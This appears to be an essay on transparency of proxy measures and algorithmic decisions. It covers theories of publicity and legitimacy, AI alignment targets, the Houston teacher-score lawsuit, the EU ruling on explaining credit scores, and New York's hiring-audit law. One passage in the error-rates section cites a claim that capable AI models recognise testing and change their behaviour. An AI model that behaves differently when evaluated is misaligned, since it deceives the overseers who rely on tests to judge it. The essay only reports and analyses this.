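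Andrew Lister develops this last point in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019), which partly defends Williams's side. He argues that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their part too, and that this condition is part of social justice itself, not just a way to keep society stable. If so, people need to know whether others are complying before they can know what they owe. But he adds that some duties don't depend on reciprocity, because people owe them to third parties. For example, a father still has to feed his children even if other fathers neglect theirs.

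In *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Rawls held a view of publicity strict enough to rule out Cohen's position. In *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity*, Casal suggests that supporters of an egalitarian ethos could restate it as more precise public rules that would satisfy Williams. She calls this only a partial victory for Cohen, because followers of Rawls could adopt the same rules.

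These philosophers were arguing about justice, so applying their work to proxies is an inference. Cohen's distinction between justice and rules of regulation fits proxies well. A true objective, such as understanding algebra, is like justice because it can matter even if nobody can check it. A proxy is like a rule of regulation because people choose it to govern what someone does. Cohen's reply to Williams therefore does not justify the district's use of an opaque index, but it does support the district in criticising a vendor that hits every published target while its pupils learn very little.

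Casal's compromise has a drawback when someone has an incentive to game the rule. A couple could replace "share the housework fairly" with "take turns washing up", which is easy to check. But this rule is only a subset proxy for fairness, so a selfish husband could take his turn at the sink and leave everything else to his wife.

Lister's argument applies most naturally to competing vendors. A vendor that refuses to inflate its scores may lose contracts to one that does, so it has a fair claim to know that its rivals are following the rules. But it also has a duty to its pupils, who are third parties to this competition. If a rival cheats, the vendor might be justified in complaining to the district, but not in teaching pupils badly to keep up.

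### Criteria for what an AI system should pursue

AI researchers have begun to ask that the standards they use to train models be something like public rules. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. Examples include a set of human comparisons between answers and a written list of principles.

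"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" proposes six criteria for a good alignment target. Three concern how well the target guides a model. It should be fine-grained enough to give advice in particular situations, generalise to situations nobody has faced before, and improve as more people contribute. The other three are political. The target should be robust, meaning that a well-funded group can't easily manipulate it, and legitimate, meaning that the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values behind it. It should also be auditable, so that people can explore how it came about and see which values shaped a particular answer.

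Klingefjord and colleagues divide legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy depends on whether participants believe the process consulted the right people and counted their views properly. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results compare well with those of other processes, look like good compromises, and can be verified in some way. Voting does well on input legitimacy but collects little detail. Court opinions are detailed, but a small elite writes them.

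By these criteria, training on human comparisons does badly. Anyone with access can read the comparisons, but they can't easily tell which values each one reflects or how it changed the model. The comparisons also usually come from a small group of paid workers following a company's instructions. A short written constitution is easier to read, but its principles are often vague, and it doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict. Developers using either method can therefore disclose a great deal and still leave people unable to check how the model reached an answer.

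In their alternative, a chatbot first interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. A participant might begin with a slogan such as "pro-choice" and end up with a more specific value, such as helping the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph", which records which values people considered wiser in which situations.

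They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top without anyone choosing experts in advance.

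These results are encouraging for input legitimacy, especially on such a divisive subject. They are much weaker evidence of output legitimacy, because the researchers left training a model for later work. A readable graph doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will follow it, or that anyone could trace the model's answers back to the graph. The researchers also tested robustness to slogans and ideological disputes, but left hacking and determined bad actors to future research.

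### A good objective and the right to impose it

A system can pursue a good objective that nobody had the right to impose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) therefore distinguishes alignment from legitimacy. Alignment concerns whether a system has the right objectives and behaves safely. Legitimacy concerns what gives someone the right to set those objectives, and whether the people who live under them accept that authority. Abiri's example is social media, which made it far easier to speak and organise, although many people still objected to a few companies controlling what the public sees.

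Meta tried to answer this objection by setting up an Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions and publishes its reasons, as a court does. Abiri thinks such procedures can make the company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its power to make them. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he argues similarly that publishing an AI model's constitution lets people debate its principles, but that individual decisions may remain opaque and the public still had no part in writing the principles. He proposes that citizens help draft a constitution that developers would have to use.

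Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that someone holds power rightfully. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that this belief is not enough, because people can be wrong. For example, the public regarded Volkswagen as an upstanding company until its misconduct came to light. People may be especially bad at judging automated systems, because software can look more objective than it is and people stop questioning services they use every day.

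The disagreement affects what the survey of 500 Americans shows. If legitimacy is a matter of belief, 89% approval is direct evidence of it, at least among participants. If Stone and Mittelstadt are right, the approval is only indirect evidence, since participants could approve of a process that gave them no real power. Their view seems better for deciding whether a district is entitled to use an index, while Abiri's is more useful for predicting whether parents will tolerate it.

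Stone and Mittelstadt also separate legitimacy from fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who has power, how they use it and what they use it for. Transparency and a chance to contest decisions concern how someone uses power, while legitimacy, in their sense, mainly concerns who is entitled to it. A vendor could therefore publish all its code and still have no right to decide what counts as understanding algebra.

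They accept that an organisation with legitimate authority doesn't need new permission every time it buys software. An elected school board can already decide how to test pupils. But when an outside company takes over choices the institution used to make, the company gains a new kind of power, which needs its own justification. They give the example of COMPAS, whose developer came to influence decisions about detaining people before trial.

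The tutor's vendor would gain a similar power by choosing the index's 40 signals and their weights. Consent could not easily justify this, because children have to go to school and their parents can't meaningfully agree to a formula they don't understand. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. The board could vote to adopt the index, but it would need to know what it was voting for. If it knew only that the index was "AI-powered", it would be leaving the decision to the vendor. The district therefore has a reason to demand disclosure, even if publicity and legitimacy are different things.

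### Three positions on the tutor's index

None of these sources discusses an algebra tutor, so applying their arguments to the 40-signal index takes some judgement. Suppose the district wants to use the index to assign pupils to maths classes.

On the strictest view, a school may not use the index to place pupils in classes unless pupils and parents can find out what it rewards and check a score. Williams's concern for autonomy supports this. A girl who goes into a lower class because she scored 64 should be able to find out what she needed to do differently. If nobody can tell her, she can't accept the decision as fair or explain why it is wrong.

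But the strict view would also forbid some very good measures, such as the neural network that found signs of knee pain in X-rays that doctors' standard scale missed. It might even forbid an experienced teacher's judgement, since a parent can't recompute that either. Rawls asked only that people be able to verify compliance well enough, and probably only in aggregate, so he need not hold the strict view.

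The district could instead treat publicity as one value among several and weigh it against accuracy. This fits the reply to Cohen based on costs. If the district uses the index only to choose a pupil's next practice exercise, a mistake wastes five minutes and a short explanation is enough. If it uses the index to place her in a class for a year, she has a much stronger claim to know how the index works.

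Letting people check a measure can also make it more accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pupils need the lower class. The weekly test misses 60 of them and wrongly selects 50 others, making 110 mistakes. The index misses 40 and wrongly selects 50, making 90. If parents can re-mark the test and get half of the wrongful selections reversed, its mistakes fall to 85. The index still makes 90 because nobody can find its mistakes to correct them.

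Publicity may always lose when weighed against accuracy, because the vendor can measure its index's accuracy while nobody measures what pupils lose by not understanding their scores. The vendor also has a stake in the decision, and may claim that hiding the index from parents prevents gaming. Secrecy could only stop gaming by pupils, such as pressing "try again" to raise their scores, because the vendor built the index and already knows how it works.

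The district must therefore be able to defend the measure openly, even if it trades off other parts of publicity. It may have good reasons to withhold a weight or a question for a time, but it should never use an index that it would be ashamed to describe to parents, or mislead them about what the index is for.

A third possibility is to let trusted auditors inspect the index on everyone's behalf. This works well when the vendor chooses to withhold the formula. Auditors could confirm that the vendor applied the same formula to every pupil, test whether scores predicted later performance, and look for groups that the index misjudged. Parents would then know something about compliance across the district without checking each pupil's score.

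Auditors are less help with technical opacity, when an index is so complicated that even an expert with full access can't explain a score. They also don't know the pupils. A parent may remember that her daughter was ill for two of the four weeks the index covered, or that the girl's brother used her account, but an auditor looking at the logs would probably see nothing wrong.

Trust in auditors also depends on who pays them and what they may publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic was more useful because METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Parents would have much less reason to trust an auditor that the vendor chose and that could publish only with the vendor's approval.

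Auditors can therefore replace public inspection of the formula, but not a pupil's chance to challenge her own result. For cases where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri suggests several substitutes, including published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. The district could publish what the index is meant to measure and which kinds of signals it uses, give auditors the rest, and let any parent who disputes a placement ask for a teacher to interview the child. The teacher would use the published definition of understanding, explain the result to the parent, and be able to overrule the index. Interviews would cost money, but only some parents would ask for them. The district should also interview a random sample of other pupils, because some parents may not complain when the index is wrong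 about their child.

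## What courts and statutes require to be disclosed

A parent who disputes her daughter's class placement may have a legal as well as a moral right to an explanation, depending on where she lives and what the decision affects. An American court has heard a similar case, in which a school district could not explain the scores it had bought from a vendor to rate its teachers.

### Houston's teacher scores

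In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district began rating teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved. For several years this counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district used EVAAS, a "value-added" model from the software company SAS, which the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes. The model compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Roughly,

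teacher's index = (pupils' growth − average growth) / standard error.

An index of 2 or more received the top rating, "well above", and an index under −2 received the bottom one, "well below". An index from −1 up to 1 counted as no detectable difference from average.

Dividing by the standard error makes a teacher less likely to get a bad rating because of a few unlucky results, but the index then doesn't show how far the pupils fell short of average growth. Suppose one teacher's pupils fall 3 points short with a standard error of 2, and another's fall 1.5 points short with a standard error of 0.7. Their indices are −1.5 and −2.1. The second teacher gets the worse rating, although her pupils fell short by half as much.

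The district treated teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. Between 2011 and 2014, the share it "exited" each year rose from 20.3% to 25.0%.

SAS treated its software as a trade secret and refused to show it to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. An expert for the teachers also failed to reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost more money and might change every other teacher's score.

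### The due process ruling and the settlement

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, a state may not take someone's property without due process, and a teacher's right to keep her job for the length of her contract counts as property. Texas teachers facing dismissal already had a right to a hearing, but the union argued that a hearing was of little use to a teacher who couldn't check the score the district was using against her.

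Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith agreed in May 2017. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought a general description of EVAAS was not enough for the teachers, just as knowing the laboratory's general methods had not been enough for the controllers. Because each score depended on other teachers' data, a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify her own.

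The ruling was fairly narrow. Smith allowed the due process claim to go to trial without finally deciding it, and he rejected the teachers' other three claims. One was that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. Smith rejected it because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The other two were that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection. Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

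Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from whether a correct score measured effectiveness. Under due process, teachers could challenge errors in the calculation, such as a mistyped test result. The measure itself only had to be rational, so the ruling offers very little protection against poor construct validity. It would not have helped the New York teacher who scored 6 one year and 96 the next if both scores were calculated correctly.

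The district settled in October 2017. It agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using the evaluation method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. But no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, and a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts. The reasoning also depended on the teachers' property interest in their jobs, so a pupil in a lower maths class might not have a similar claim.

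### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law gives people a right to an explanation even when much less is at stake. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

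The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule in the case of a woman identified as CK, but the company gave her no further information. She asked a Vienna court to enforce the decision, and it appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also called for a list of scores the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

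In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case referred by a Vienna court, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The court based this on the right's purpose, reasoning that people can't effectively use their separate GDPR right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

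A bare formula isn't enough because the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and most people could not tell from a complex formula why a company had turned them down. A detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, suggests telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For example, a credit agency might say, "If you had lived at your address for three years instead of one, your score would have been 62 instead of 55, and you would have passed."

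An explanation like this would also help a parent understand her daughter's score on the tutor's index. But when a score depends on 40 signals, many different changes could have raised it, and a vendor could choose to mention the least embarrassing one or make a mistake. A parent who hears that fewer hints would have put her daughter in the higher class can understand the claim without being able to test it. The Houston teachers wanted enough information to find errors, which takes more than an explanation they could follow.

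The Court of Justice has ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* that a company may still be able to comply without disclosing the full secret.

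This seems better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy, but it requires an authority with the time and expertise to examine the scoring system. This part of the GDPR also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a teacher used the index as one piece of evidence and really decided the placement herself, the pupil might not have the same claim to an explanation.

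### New York City's impact ratio

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law doesn't require them to explain individual decisions.

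The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 280 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 28% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. They calculate the ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

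American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a lawsuit under other laws.

Anyone with the selection figures can check the ratio by simple division, but few employers seem to have published one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool only assists human recruiters.

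Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because an employer that sees a bad ratio has a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

Official enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, where the agency had found one. Complaints from applicants are unlikely to make up for this, since people who never receive a notice may not know that software rejected them.

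The impact ratio's main weakness is that it ignores whether a tool selects qualified people, and better compliance would not fix that. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 in each group are qualified. A tool selects the 400 qualified men but picks 400 women at random. About 160 of those women will be qualified, so the tool rejects about 240 qualified women and no qualified men. The impact ratio is still 1.0 because the tool selects men and women at the same rate.

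A low ratio can be misleading too. If 40% of the men who apply and 28% of the women are qualified, a tool that makes no mistakes will have a ratio of 0.70. An employer should still ask why a smaller share of the women were qualified, but changing the tool might not help. The required ratios also leave out age and disability, and they don't show how uncertain the result is. With only 25 applicants of each sex, selecting 7 women and 10 men gives a ratio of 0.70, but selecting two more women would raise it to 0.90.

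### Error rates as a reason for further disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that organisations also disclose how often their systems make mistakes. They treat anyone who makes important decisions about people's jobs, credit or education as partly an agent of the public. Such an agent may choose a cheap proxy because its errors harm other people, and then keep the proxy secret to hide this. It would say that the secrecy prevents gaming or protects a trade secret, which would sometimes be true.

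They suggest several ways to test these excuses. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions hold: the proxy matches the objective loosely, people can change the features it measures, doing so is worth the effort, and the change raises their score without making them more deserving. Nobody can change their age, for example, so fear of gaming is no reason to hide that a formula uses it. Trade secrecy can encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying a product that was expensive to develop. That argument is much weaker when a government pays a company to build a system, because the contract already covers the cost.

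One proposal would start by requiring disclosure of how each important system's decisions vary between groups and of its error profile, the pattern of errors it makes. A "positive" decision is one that benefits the person, so rejecting a qualified applicant is a false negative and hiring an unqualified one is a false positive. Publishing the rates of these errors would not tell applicants how to cheat or competitors how to build the system.

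Lopsided errors can reveal a conflict of interest. A lender loses money when a borrower doesn't repay but may barely notice the loss from turning away someone who would have repaid, so it may reject too many good borrowers. Some lopsidedness is reasonable, since refusing food aid to a family that needs it is worse than giving it to one that doesn't. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore let the organisation justify the pattern and require it to disclose more if it couldn't. They would treat large differences in errors between groups the same way.

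How much more it should disclose depends on the quality of the proxy:

| Quality of proxy | Gaming as a reason for secrecy | Trade secrecy as a reason | Disclosure they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: few errors of either kind, in every group | Usually weak | Strongest, but not unlimited | Usually full if no commercial interests are involved, otherwise limited |
| Moderate | Sometimes good | Sometimes good | Tailored to the audience, with more if errors are lopsided or unequal |
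| Low: many errors of both kinds | Weak | Weak | Extensive and public |

They think high-quality proxies are hard to game because whatever makes a proxy accurate usually also makes faking it take a lot of effort. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Few people without that devotion would volunteer for ten hours a week for five years just to get the job. Many might volunteer for ten hours in total, which is why ten hours of volunteering is a poor proxy. Some accurate proxies are still easy to game, and an organisation that has one should have to explain why.

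Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming a low-quality proxy hardly matters, because someone who changes their behaviour to get a better result may well be correcting a mistake. This seems too strong. The phone data in the Kenyan experiment predicted income very poorly, yet across all the characteristics tested, disclosure still made the standard rules noticeably less accurate. A better argument for disclosing a low-quality proxy is that it has little accuracy to lose. Cofone and Strandburg do accept that a rough proxy can be reasonable as a cheap first cut before a more careful review.

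Moderate proxies are the hardest case, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping one secret is sometimes best for society. The system's errors can still help test an organisation's excuse for secrecy. If the system already gives benefits to many people who don't deserve them, its owner apparently doesn't mind this kind of error much, so a sudden concern about gaming is suspicious. If the system makes few such errors but rejects many deserving people, the concern is more believable, but disclosure would also help more people correct mistakes.

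One proposal is to tailor disclosure to the audience. The public might get the system's error rates, its purpose and a description of its training data, while auditors, a government agency or a court could examine the code in confidence. A union or public interest group could also examine the code on people's behalf.

The proposal depends on a good standard for what counts as an error. For the health-cost algorithm, an error profile that used costs as the standard would have looked reassuring, because the racial disparity appeared only in patients' health. An organisation that chooses its own standard could therefore hide the problem the disclosure is supposed to reveal.

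Measured errors may also be less informative for the most capable AI systems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can largely address the secrecy around simple tools such as COMPAS, but not the opacity of models that recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A low error rate in a test might then be weak evidence of a low error rate in ordinary use. Rost's wider comparison covers only six cases and uses one person's ratings, but this concern doesn't depend on those ratings.

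### Applying the proposal to Houston

Cofone and Strandburg don't discuss the Houston case, but it is a useful test of their proposal. Under the proposal, an organisation that can't provide an error profile for an important system fails a minimum standard, and regulators could ban it from using the system. The district would have failed at this first step, since it did not check whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, let alone how often the scores were wrong about a teacher.

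If error rates are unknown, Cofone and Strandburg would compare outcomes across demographic groups. Houston could easily have published this comparison. The union alleged that the scores were biased against teachers of certain types and sizes of class, so the district could also have compared teachers' scores by class type and size. Large differences would not prove bias, since one group of teachers might be less effective, but the district would have had to explain them.

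The district could have estimated the errors in the EVAAS scores by sending trained observers who didn't know the scores to watch a sample of teachers. Its existing classroom ratings might not have been suitable, because the union said that supervisors had to bring them into line with the scores. The district denied this, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas left the dispute unresolved. If the union was right, the ratings would have agreed with the scores even if the scores were wrong.

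Suppose the observers' results implied that 100 of 1,000 teachers were ineffective, and that EVAAS flagged 60 of these along with 90 good teachers. It would have made 130 mistakes, an error rate of only 13%, but 60% of the teachers it flagged would have been good. A district that planned to dismiss most of the flagged teachers should have to justify that. The court's rationality test did not require this, which is a strong argument for the proposal.

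If EVAAS turned out to be a moderate proxy like this one, the arguments for secrecy would have some weight. Teachers might use a published formula to drill pupils for the test, and SAS licensed the product commercially and had a similar one in Tennessee. Cofone and Strandburg would then probably favour letting independent auditors, or experts working for the union, examine the system in confidence. Those examiners would need the data and working software as well as the code, since the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores.

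A teacher could not learn from even a good error profile whether SAS had linked her to the wrong pupils. Due process would still require that someone be able to check her score before the district dismissed her. If SAS refused to allow this even in confidence, the district could still use EVAAS as a rough guide to which teachers to observe, and base any dismissal on evidence the teacher could see and challenge.
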